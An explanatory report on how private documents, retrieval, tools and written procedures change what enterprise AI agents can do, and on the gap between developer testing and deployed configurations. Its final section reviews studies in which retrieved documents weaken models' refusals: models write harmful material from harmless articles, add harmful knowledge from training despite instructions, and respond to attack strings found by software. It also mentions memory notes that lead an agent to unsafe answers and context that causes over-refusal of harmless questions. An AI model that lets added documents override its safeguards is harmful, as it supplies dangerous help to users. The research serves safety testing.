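# Enterprise AI agents built on private documents: abilities the model's developer never trained or tested

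## How an organisation's documents and tools change what a model can do

An enterprise AI agent is a general-purpose language model that an organisation has connected to its own documents, databases and software so that the model can carry out work there as well as answer questions. The developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model on a very large body of text and supplies it to others for many uses. The deployer, which might be a bank, a hospital or an army, adds private material, which the developer has usually never seen, and uses the agent in its work.

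Agents of this kind are becoming common in large companies. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more reported scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Respondents were describing their own employers (595 of them at large companies), so the 40% figure is a rough estimate of adoption, and it doesn't measure how well the agents work.

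A model that was never trained on a company's rules can file a compliant expense claim once someone gives it those rules and a login. It can do this without retraining, and quite possibly without anyone having tested it on that task.

### Six ways to give a model private knowledge

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes three places where a system built on a language model can hold information. The weights are the numbers set during training. They hold a compressed, lossy trace of the training text, and ordinary use does not change them. The context is the text the model receives when it is used, and that text affects the output only while it remains in the context. External stores are files, databases and logs outside the model, from which software copies pieces into the context.

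In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an employee asks Claude, the company's model, to submit the receipts from a business trip, and the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The cap is private, so a model can't work it out from public text, however capable it is. Deployers have six common ways of giving the model this information, and only the last one below, fine-tuning, changes its weights.

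The simplest way to give a model a document, such as an expense policy, is to paste it into the context. The model can then use it until the conversation ends. Unless the deployer runs a downloadable model on its own machines, a copy goes to whoever runs the model, often the developer or a cloud company. The contract and the product's settings determine how long that provider keeps the copy. Lin notes that providers may reuse logs for later training, so a deployer needs to ask where each copy is stored, who can read it and how long they keep it.

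Employees can't paste in the right policy when it is one of a hundred thousand files and nobody remembers which. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or retrieval for short, automates the search. Software first splits every document into passages, often a few hundred words each. A smaller model then turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores these lists in an index. When an employee asks about hotel limits, the same small model embeds the question, and the software looks for passages whose lists point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. A ranking step often reorders the best candidates more carefully. The software then puts the top few passages into the context next to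 the question, and the general model writes its answer from them. McKinsey runs a retrieval system over its internal documents.

The software can introduce errors before the general model runs. If it separates a rule from its exception, the model may receive only the rule. The deployer or a vendor it pays holds the collection and the index, and the model's host receives only the selected passages. But if the deployer uses an embedding model hosted by another company, it has already sent every document through that company's machines.

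Connectors and tools let the model reach other systems. A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a database query or an email client. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the harness (the software around the model) runs it and puts the result back into the context. The model then chooses what to do next. This loop turns a model into an agent. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created and later gave to a foundation. Without tools, Claude could read the hotel receipt but could not file it. The records stay in the deployer's systems, and the deployer's permissions determine which of them the model can open, but any record it opens enters the context just as pasted text would. Tools also make mistakes more serious, because a mistaken call can send a message or overwrite a record.

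Written procedures give the model know-how, such as the order of the steps, the exceptions, and what to do when something fails. In the expense example, the instruction might be to flag anything over a hundred dollars. A short procedure can go in the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions and which the model receives before any user's request. A long one can go in a file that the agent opens when a task needs it. The deployer writes and keeps these texts, and the harness sends them to the model's host as part of the context.

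Memory is a store that the harness writes to and reads from between sessions. An agent might save a note that the cap in Paris is higher, and the harness puts that note back into the context on the next trip. The model's weights stay the same, although this looks like learning to the user. Whoever runs the product, which may be the deployer or the developer, holds the notes. The harness will keep putting a wrong note back into the context until someone deletes it.

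Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller body of data, such as ten thousand past claims with the decisions on them. The data has to go to whoever does the training. Some trace of it stays in the new weights, and nobody can delete a single document from those as they could from a folder. Lin stresses that fine-tuning changes the same weights that carry the model's knowledge and skills, so it can shift what the model refuses or leaves out. Fine-tuning is also a poor way to handle facts that change. When the cap goes up in January, a fine-tuned model needs another round of training, whereas a retrieval system needs one new file.

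Lin cites a test called FreshQA, on which retrieval improved the factual accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 32.6 to 49.0% relative to the same model without it. GeneGPT, a system that connects the OpenAI model Codex to public genomics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The genomics result is harder to interpret because it covers several models instead of comparing one model with and without tools. Neither test used private documents, so the results show that retrieval and tools can improve a model's performance, but not how much a given company's files would add.

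### Configurations and the assurance gap

A configuration is a particular combination of model, harness, documents and tools. Ability is best defined at this level, so that a configuration can do a task if it finishes the task at some stated rate over repeated runs. The claim "GPT-4 can do X" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the harness, documents and tools. Lin likewise recommends treating the deployed configuration as the unit of evaluation and recording its prompts, retrieval, tools and memory.

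A configuration (M, H, D, T) consists of a model, a harness, documents and tools. Before release, the developer tests M with its own harness, documents and tools, and publishes the results in a system card. The deployer then runs the same M with a different H, D and T. Assurance is evidence, ideally checked by someone independent, that a system does what it should and nothing it should not. The assurance gap is the difference between the configurations someone has tested and the ones in use.

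The developer cannot test every combination of documents and tools that a model might be given. A single deployer with 10 document collections and 20 tools, each of which can be switched on or off, has 2^30 possible combinations, or about 1.07 billion, even if the documents never change. Testing them all at one minute each would take roughly two thousand years.

Testers don't need to try all billion combinations, because nobody uses most of them and testers in every field sample. Thirty switches make only 435 pairs, so a tester could run every pair of components together at least once in a modest number of runs. A deployer needs to test only the few configurations it uses. The document collection, D, is a harder problem, because a developer can sample from a billion combinations of known parts but not from documents it has never seen.

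In at least some cases, the untested configurations behave differently enough to matter. *HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark of 128 simulated workflows, compared 14 pairings of model and harness and found that the safety ranking of the models can change substantially from one harness to another. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) recommends repeating safety tests whenever the model, the instructions, the tools or the logic that connects them changes. It still counts a good result for the bare model as a useful starting point, which seems right, because every configuration includes the model the developer tested.

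### The dispute over the word "capability"

One can reasonably argue that a deployer's documents give a model no new abilities. The developer trained the model to read and follow instructions, and a company manual gives it something to apply that skill to, just as a new employee can use the manual without becoming cleverer by receiving it. Anthropic writes that the model "is where core capabilities come from", but adds that an agent's behaviour depends on all of its layers.

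Some evidence supports the developers' position. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, when run in the official harness. It scored about three times as high in a harness that kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. The model had no further training between the two runs, so a natural interpretation is that it already had the ability and the official harness hid it.

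People who worry about safety tend to care about whether the task gets done. A model that reads well still cannot produce a compliant expense claim until it has the policy's nightly cap. The distinction between reading well and completing the task matters in practice when the document is a restricted laboratory protocol, because someone may be able to get the protocol carried out who could not before the model had the document.

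The puzzle scores fit this view just as well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a later OpenAI model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning between requests. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model still scored 96.7% in the second harness with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. A tester who had only the standard harness would have underestimated the model by 37 points. Neither harness contained private documents, so these scores don't show how much documents add. CL-bench provides more direct evidence because it tests whether models can learn new things from documents they receive with the question.

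Much of this dispute is about the word "ability", since both sides can accept every number above. In practice, they disagree about who has to test. If ability belongs to the model, a developer that tests with a strong enough harness can find something close to the upper limit, and deployers can rely on that result. But when a task depends on a private document, the developer's test lacks the information that makes the task possible. This objection seems hard to answer, and it is the reason for defining ability by configuration. The model's general skill still limits how much a document can help, though. For example, a model that loses its place in a forty-step procedure will gain little from having the procedure in front of it.

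### Two trials with doctors

In a rare example from medicine, researchers kept the tasks and scoring the same and changed how people used the model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All the physicians could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly assigned half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so they could not have been in the model's training data. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis.

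The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, using a prompt that the researchers had refined. So the doctors gained little or nothing from access to a model that outscored them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, points out that the interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, and that the trial did not test any of the explanations the researchers proposed, such as poor prompting.

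Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the prompting explanation with the same cases and scoring. They did no fine-tuning, but gave GPT-4 a long system prompt telling it to analyse the case independently, compare its view with the doctor's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise both. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they answered first and then consulted the model, compared with a baseline of 75% with conventional resources. The researchers write that their version has "capabilities not available in the standard ChatGPT interface". They had added only text, so their use of "capabilities" is an example of the dispute over the word.

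Lin's conclusion that "The model did not change; the workflow did" is a little too strong. The trials ran about a year apart, and Everett and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may have updated the model in between. Their participants also had more experience with such tools. The second trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% comes from the first answers of doctors who then consulted the model, and some of their rise to 82% may come from simply looking at the case again. The 85% is more reliable evidence because it comes from a different, randomly assigned group, though doctors who know that help is coming may try less hard on a first answer. The researchers call the work exploratory.

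Factors other than workflow also matter. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial, in which 92 physicians made decisions about managing patients and GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points. The task was managing patients rather than diagnosing them, which may explain part of the contrast with the first diagnostic trial.

The model alone scored a median of 92% in the first diagnostic trial and 89.5% in the second, despite different prompts and graders. This is decent evidence that the results of testing a model stay useful to a deployer. But a hospital could not have learned from such a test that its doctors would score 76% with ordinary access to the model, or that the redesigned system had a fault. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model in that system to form its own view before considering the doctor's. In a sample of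 cases where the doctor's answers were already in the context, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model went first, its list contained all three of a doctor's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. The researchers found this by reading transcripts of their own configuration in use.

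## Tests of whether models learn new skills from documents they are given

Researchers can measure what a document adds by giving a model the same tasks with and without the document in its context and comparing the scores. The test requires a subject that was not in the model's training data, which is hard to find because developers train large models on so much of the public web.

### A grammar book for Kalamang

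*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) tests whether a model can translate between English and Kalamang using reference material it is given. Kalamang is a newly documented language with almost no presence online. *Cartridges* (2025) describes the material as a grammar book, a bilingual word list and 375 sentences with their translations.

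Tanzer and colleagues concluded that models can learn to translate from the book. They also gave the task to a person who was not fluent in Kalamang. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that this person may have learned from the test sentences while working through them, and that each test set had only 50 short, easy sentences. The person's result is therefore at best a rough guide to how close the models came to human performance.

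Aycock and colleagues suspected that the models were learning from the book's example sentences and getting little from its explanations of grammar. They split the book into those two parts and gave each to Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models at the time. They scored its translations of 100 test sentences with chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short runs of characters and words a translation shares with a reference translation.

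| Material in the context | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Whole grammar book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's example sentences and word pairs | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |

The book roughly tripled the model's score, so the model could do something with the book that it could not do without it. Its translations were still far from good. A simple program that replaced each word with its dictionary entry scored between 18 and 19.

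The examples and word pairs make up less than a fifth of the book's text, yet the model translated into English as well with them alone as with the whole book. When translating into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book. Aycock and colleagues attribute this gain to vocabulary, because the rest of the book contains additional Kalamang words. Across their set-ups, the share of the test's words that appeared in the context predicted the score. They found no evidence that the model used the grammatical explanations to translate.

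That finding is limited to two models from 2024, Gemini and a small Llama model, and to a grammar written for linguists, who do not need it to teach them the language. Aycock and colleagues also had Gemini label the parts of Kalamang words, a task closer to grammar. It got 40.1% right with the whole book, 45.4% with only the book's examples, and 46.1% with the examples and a long list of grammatical features.

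Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned a small translation model on the book's example sentences, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. The model scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, against 26.6 for Gemini with the same sentences in its context, but Gemini scored higher when translating into English (33.1 against 28.6). For a deployer with plenty of worked examples and one fixed task, putting the documents in the context is not obviously the best choice.

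### CL-bench

Few companies need a model to learn a language. CL-bench tests whether models can learn from material closer to what organisations hold, such as product manuals, regulations, technical documentation and experimental data. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Fudan University and the Chinese technology company Tencent, released it in February of that year. It has 500 contexts, 1,899 tasks based on them, and 31,607 marking criteria. Specialists wrote all of it and spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks.

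The specialists had three ways of keeping the knowledge out of the models' training data. They invented some of it, such as a legal system for a fictional country, with precedents. They altered existing material, such as historical events or technical specifications. They also used real documents that were obscure or very recent.

The tasks fall into four families. In 663 of them, the model has to reason from specialist knowledge, for instance to decide a case under the fictional law. Another 566 involve a new system of rules, such as a game or a programming language. In 471, the model has to carry out a procedure from a document such as an operating manual. The remaining 199 contain data or a simulated environment, and the model has to work out the underlying pattern.

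Each criterion is a yes-or-no question about the answer, and a task has 16.6 of them on average. The model solves a task only if its answer meets every criterion. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, marked the answers. Two other models agreed with its verdicts more than 90% of the time, and so did human checkers on a sample of 100 answers. This agreement is decent, but marking errors could still matter because most scores lie between 13 and 24%.

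GPT-5.1 was also the best of the ten models that Dou and colleagues tested, solving 23.7% of the tasks compared with an average of 17.2%. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%, so upgrading to the latest model doesn't guarantee an improvement. The models did worst on tasks that required finding a pattern in data, solving an average of 11.8%.

When Dou and colleagues removed the documents, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a random sample of 1,000 tasks. The rise from 0.9% without the documents to about 24% with them is good evidence that documents can make a model able to do things it otherwise could not, but weaker evidence that the knowledge was new to the model. For example, one context is Ontario's regulation on lifts and similar devices, a published law, and the question is which corporation "this document" keeps referring to. Nobody could answer that without the document, even if they already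 knew Ontario's laws.

#### A drone delivery

One task shows how a model can understand most of a document and still fail. The model receives the documentation for a drone system called SkyNet Logistics, with sections on navigation, payload and safety. Its standing instructions are to turn an operator's requests into simple program code, using only functions listed in the documentation. It must also refuse unsafe requests and offer a compliant alternative.

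The operator wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and insists on using a function called force_launch_override() to skip the safety checks. The model has to identify that this function doesn't exist and refuse to use it. It then has to write code for a legal version of the flight, following the safety section's rule that the program must request airspace through Safety_request_airspace(). The code must also include the drone's number and the destination.

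Google's Gemini 3 Pro got the first step right, but its alternative left out the airspace request and did not fill in the drone or the sector. It met only two of the four criteria, so it failed. The strict rule seems fair here, because a flight plan is of little use without airspace clearance.

In other tasks the rule is probably stricter than most users would be. GPT-5.2 had to find the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field from measurements of its path. It gave the correct answer, 27.0 degrees, and showed its working, but failed because it did not state the units of the data or explain why it assumed the field pointed in a particular direction.

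The 23.7% doesn't measure how often an answer would be good enough to use. It also can't be compared with human performance, because Dou and colleagues did not measure how many tasks people would solve. They note that the experts who wrote the documents would have an unfair advantage, and that people outside the field might lack the background to follow them.

#### Why the models failed

Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error, and one answer could have several. In its failures, GPT-5.1 overlooked material in the context 55.3% of the time, misapplied it 61.5% of the time, and broke a formatting instruction 35.3% of the time. Stronger models overlooked less, but every model misapplied material in at least 60% of its failures.

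Models solved fewer tasks when the context was longer. Most solved roughly 25 to 35% of tasks when the context was under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and 5 to 10% when it was over 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the long contexts, solving 16.2% of tasks. More reasoning raised its overall score only slightly, from 21.2 to 23.7%.

Performance also depended on the kind of task, even within one subject. Each of the ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks that required finding and applying a legal provision, but they did much worse on tasks that required weighing evidence and giving legal advice. If a bank's agent looks up compliance rules correctly, that is only weak evidence that it can advise on a disputed case.

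### Does a better search or a newer model fix it?

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether these failures happen because models lose track of the relevant passage. It tried twelve existing methods with GPT-5.1. Some search or reorganise the context, and others make the model check and revise its answer. Without any of them, GPT-5.1 solved 22.55% of the tasks at a medium reasoning setting. No method improved on that by more than one percentage point, and most did slightly worse.

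All twelve scores are whole multiples of a third of a percentage point, which is what a sample of 300 tasks would produce. If Zhong and colleagues did use 300 tasks, the sample was too small to show whether a method helped by two points. Still, none of the twelve results comes close to solving the problem.

Zhong and colleagues then classed 22.6% of the criteria as content, meaning the facts an answer has to state, and 55.4% as what they call specifications, meaning local rules on how to produce a valid answer. They left the rest unclassified. In their example, a model has to find anomalies in a stream of events. A rule deep in the context requires the exact label Sequence_Gap_Warning whenever an event number is missing, so a model that spots the gap but leaves out the label fails.

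Of the specification criteria, 95.5% could be traced to the task or its context, usually to an explicit statement. This figure excludes the criteria about content. But a reader could infer only 23.3% of the specifications from the user's question alone, which may be why search methods help so little. Software that looks for passages similar to the question will tend to find the facts but miss the rule about the label.

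GPT-5.1 could find these rules when told to. Zhong and colleagues had it list the requirements before answering, and its lists covered 94.4% of the specification criteria, which it had not seen. They used this in a method where the model lists the requirements, writes an answer, checks it against the list and repairs it. The method raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.14% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.14% to 22.31%. Extra computing time does not seem to explain the gain, because general self-criticism with the same amount of computing left the score unchanged.

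Most of GPT-5.1's failures do not appear to be near-misses, although the researchers describe them that way because the model met 76% of the individual criteria. Only 281 tasks, about a fifth of the failures, failed by a single criterion, and the average failed answer missed about five. A deployer therefore probably can't fix most bad answers by correcting one detail.

Newer models may do better, but there is little published evidence from CL-bench itself. AnotherWrapper, a site that compares models and prices, ranks Tencent's Hy3 first in *Cl Bench* with 23.8%, followed by MiniMax M3 with 20.5% and Seed 2.0 Mini with 14.8%. The ranking is incomplete, as it omits GPT-5.1, which would come second. Tencent also has an interest in the result. In *Hy3 preview*, it reports that it built CL-bench from its own business scenarios and that its new model has made solid gains in this kind of learning.

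*HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a related test of stronger models, measures how well agents follow long instructions over 65 tasks. It also requires an answer to meet every criterion. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed about 22% of the time, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released later, reached 36.2%. These scores can't be compared directly with the CL-bench results because the tasks are different, but they suggest that the models of mid-2026 still had this difficulty, though it was shrinking.

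CL-bench is also easier than office work in one respect, because each task comes with everything it requires in one tidy context. Real files contradict each other and go out of date. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion test from the team that made CL-bench, with 405 tasks based on messier material such as everyday messages and fragmented notes.

### Written procedures

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much written procedures help agents that use tools. The procedures came as "skills", folders of instructions that may also hold scripts or reference files. Contributors drew the skills from existing practice, and the researchers rejected any that gave away the answer to a task. Software checked the agents' work with fixed tests, so no model had to judge it.

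The current version has 87 tasks, and Li and colleagues ran each one three times with the skills and three times without, on 18 combinations of model and harness. With the skills, the average pass rate rose by 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points, and the gains also varied by field. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that the set of tasks has changed between versions, so other published figures may not match.

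| Field | Gain in points | With skills | Without skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
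| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

Li and colleagues think procedures help most where the training data contains little specialist know-how, and least in fields it covers well, like software and mathematics. This is plausible, and would mean that private documents matter most where a developer's own tests are least informative. But they did not measure how well the training data covers each field, and the table only partly supports them. If thin training data alone explained the gains, we would expect the biggest gains where models start out weakest. Finance had the lowest starting score but a below-average gain, while natural science started near the top and gained the most. Each field also had just 5 to 16 tasks, so a few unusual ones could change the ranking of fields.

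The 16.6 points probably overstate what a typical company procedure would add. While building the test, Li and colleagues threw out tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, and they gave the agent skills that someone had already matched to the task. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which proposes a more realistic test, points out that working agents have to choose from whatever library of skills is installed, often while carrying notes from earlier work. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no control group with irrelevant text of the same length.

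None of this accounts for the largest gains. On one intrusion-detection task, the pass rate rose from zero to 81.5%. A developer that tested the models without added documents would have concluded that they could not do the task, but that would have been wrong once a customer added the right folder. Wet-lab analysis was also among the ten tasks that gained most, which is relevant to laboratories that give agents their manuals.

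Skills lowered the score on 13 of the 87 tasks. The researchers found that some skills had pushed the agent into a needlessly heavy method, or away from a better one it would have chosen by itself. But the evidence of harm is fairly weak, because the largest drop was 7.4 points (4 runs out of 54), and chance could easily produce some drops of that size.

There is better evidence that the quality of the text matters. When Li and colleagues had three agents write their own skills before starting work, the agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they had with no skills. Some of the advice they wrote was wrong but stated with confidence, and some agents never opened the files they had written. Compact skills raised scores by 19.0 points, compared with 0.7 for comprehensive documentation. This fits the Kalamang result, where a fifth of the book accounted for nearly all of the benefit, and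 it is a reason for deployers to be cautious about connecting every file they own.

A model's general scores were a fair guide for deployers at the top and bottom of the ranking, but the order in the middle changed a great deal when models were given skills. Among the 15 models run in the same harness, OpenHands, GPT-5.5 came first with and without skills, and the two weakest models stayed at the bottom. GLM 5.1 rose from eighth without skills to second with them, gaining 25.7 points, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 8.4. Results also depended on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 with skills passed 61.2% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands.

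Documents can therefore give a model abilities it did not have, but a deployer can't tell from an average whether its own documents will. It can find out as Li and colleagues did, by running its agent on a sample of its real tasks, several times with the documents and several times without.

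## Whether a model's safeguards hold when documents are added

Developers mostly make models safe by training them to refuse harmful requests, and some also leave hazardous material out of the training data. Testers usually check these safeguards by questioning the model without added documents. A deployer's agent answers with documents in its context, so the test results are useful to the deployer only if the safeguards still work with documents present.

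### Harmful questions with and without Wikipedia

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without retrieval. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Meta's Llama-3-8B, to two commercial models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions came from existing safety tests and covered 16 kinds of harm. The researchers assumed a model should refuse every question in both settings.

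The document collection was English Wikipedia, split into about 20 million paragraphs. For each question, a keyword search picked the five best-matching paragraphs, and the harness put them in the model's context with an instruction to answer only from them. Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to recognise harmful text, then marked each answer as safe or unsafe.

Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and its unsafe answers spread from 7 of the 16 categories to all 16. Letting the models use their own knowledge as well as the documents made little difference.

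Harmful paragraphs in the search results are probably not the main explanation. An and colleagues had two models check each set of five paragraphs for harmful answers, and found them in only 5.3% of the sets. The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard 2 marked unsafe for seven of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
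| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Unsafe documents made every model less safe, but they were too rare to explain most of the rise in unsafe answers. About 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers were given when the documents were safe. The last column is also hard to interpret because most of the unsafe sets were about malware, and the models may have been more likely to answer malware questions regardless of the documents.

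The 9.2% figure is a poor estimate of how often a company's agent would do harm, partly because some of the 16 categories, such as tailored financial advice and the unauthorised practice of law, are harmful only in some settings. A bank or a law firm might want these from its agent. An and colleagues acknowledge this. But Llama-3-8B got worse in every category, so the debatable categories can't account for the whole rise.

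### How a harmless document can lead to an unsafe answer

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that the model gave when its documents were safe. In some, the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, it wrote a misleading speech in favour of climate change denial using an article on why people deny climate change and how to respond to them. In others, the model added harmful material from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents.

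The researchers suspect that the cause is a mismatch with safety training, which mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful questions asked directly. A request to answer from five paragraphs looks more like a summarising task, so the model may fail to refuse it. Once it starts answering, it tries to be helpful and draws on whatever it has learned. This explanation is plausible, but they did not look inside the models to check it.

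Adding one paragraph was enough to change the models' behaviour, and adding more tended to make it worse. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) also found that a single document was enough. In its experiments, making the search much more accurate neither worsened nor fixed the problem.

Further evidence suggests that the harmful material often comes from the model. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight open models real web pages on the subject of a harmful request. Even pages that warned against the harm raised the models' compliance by 25% on average, compared with no page. The effect was strongest when the page was relevant to the request, which is a problem because retrieval is meant to find relevant pages.

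Compliance also depended on the harness. The model complied less when it fetched the page before receiving the harmful request, and average harmfulness fell from 2.66 to 2.44 on a five-point scale. A deployer could get this modest reduction without changing the model or the documents.

An agent's memory can have a similar effect. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes cases where notes from harmless earlier tasks led an agent to respond unsafely when it would otherwise have responded safely, apparently because the notes were all about completing tasks. Documents can also make a model too cautious. According to *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), harmful text in the context can lead models to refuse harmless questions.

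A model can also look safe because it is bad at using documents. An and colleagues tested this with 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs. Google's Gemma-7B answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, while no other model refused more than 5%. Its low rate of unsafe answers is therefore weaker evidence of safety. But a model can be both safe and good at using documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the most harmless questions correctly (77.8%) and also gave the fewest unsafe answers with retrieval.

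### Whether the safer model stays safer

When An and colleagues added documents, the ranking of the models from safest to least safe mostly stayed the same. The rank correlation between the rankings with and without documents is about 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the three least safe models kept their places. Many of the questions that got unsafe answers without documents also got them with documents. Poor safety results without documents are therefore decent evidence for avoiding a model.

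Testing without documents was much less useful for choosing among the best models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B tied at 0.3% without documents, but with retrieval Claude's overall rate was about 1% and Llama's was 9.2%.

Known attacks did not carry over well either. An and colleagues used software to find strings of text that make a model comply when added to a harmful question. Most of the strings that worked on Llama-3-8B alone failed once it had documents. Strings tuned with documents in the context did better, but adding a string to the question also changed which documents the search returned, which weakened the attack. This is mildly good news for deployers, but it also means that testers can't learn much about a retrieval system by replaying attacks that worked on the model alone. The test used only 50 questions for each of two models.

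### Separating the answer from the topic

An and colleagues let a search engine choose the documents, so they could not fully separate the effect of documents that contain the answer from that of documents only on the same topic. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, controlled for this by asking each harmful question under four conditions: with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the topic that did not include it, and with random harmless documents about subjects such as gardens.

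The study tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) on 346 questions in 20 categories, all with answers in Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. For comparison, the first column shows its accuracy on a separate set of harmless questions when it had the answer in its context.

| Model | Harmless, answer supplied | Harmful, no documents | Harmful, answer supplied | Harmful, on topic | Harmful, random documents |
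|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90.1 | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.8 | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 84.4 | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 91.9 | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

These figures measure accuracy, and some correct answers were harmless because they only described historical events. But for every model, the separate harm ratings were also highest when the documents contained the answer.

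Part of that rise comes from the documents supplying answers the models didn't have, rather than from weaker refusals. The harmless questions help separate the two effects. Ministral and Qwen answered the harmful questions about as accurately as the harmless ones, which suggests that their safety training did very little once the documents supplied the answer. Llama and Phi answered fewer than half of the harmful questions correctly, so they seem to have kept some of their protection. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions may not be equally hard.

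When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, Qwen gave harmful answers clearly more often than it did without documents. Phi's rate rose slightly, and the rates for Gemma, Llama and Ministral stayed the same or fell. In one case, a model that had refused a question without documents replied that the on-topic documents did not contain the answer, then supplied one from its training. An and colleagues had described this behaviour, but the increase in harmful answers was clear in most of their eleven models and in only one of these five.

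The difference may come from the kinds of question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked for particular facts and left out requests to write harmful material, such as the climate speech, which a model can write using a harmless article. The models were also different. It seems that harmless documents can weaken refusals, but this depends a good deal on the model and the request.

The model's answers were safest when the added documents were random, so a longer context can't be the only cause of unsafe answers. But with random documents, the model often refused because they did not cover the question, and it might well answer if a later search found better ones. Counting refusals would not reveal this, so a deployer also needs to read the model's reasons for refusing.

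The ranking of models again held only in part. Phi and Llama were the safest with and without documents, but Qwen was third safest without them and least safe when given the answer or on-topic documents. Models that did better on harmless questions also tended to answer fewer harmful ones, which is encouraging, but five models are too few to establish a pattern.

The exact rates in both studies depend heavily on which judge is used. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three safety models as judges and counted an answer as harmful when two agreed. One judge flagged 0.8% of the answers about financial crime and another flagged 23%. The overall trends were similar for all three judges, so the comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the rates themselves. An and colleagues used a single judge.

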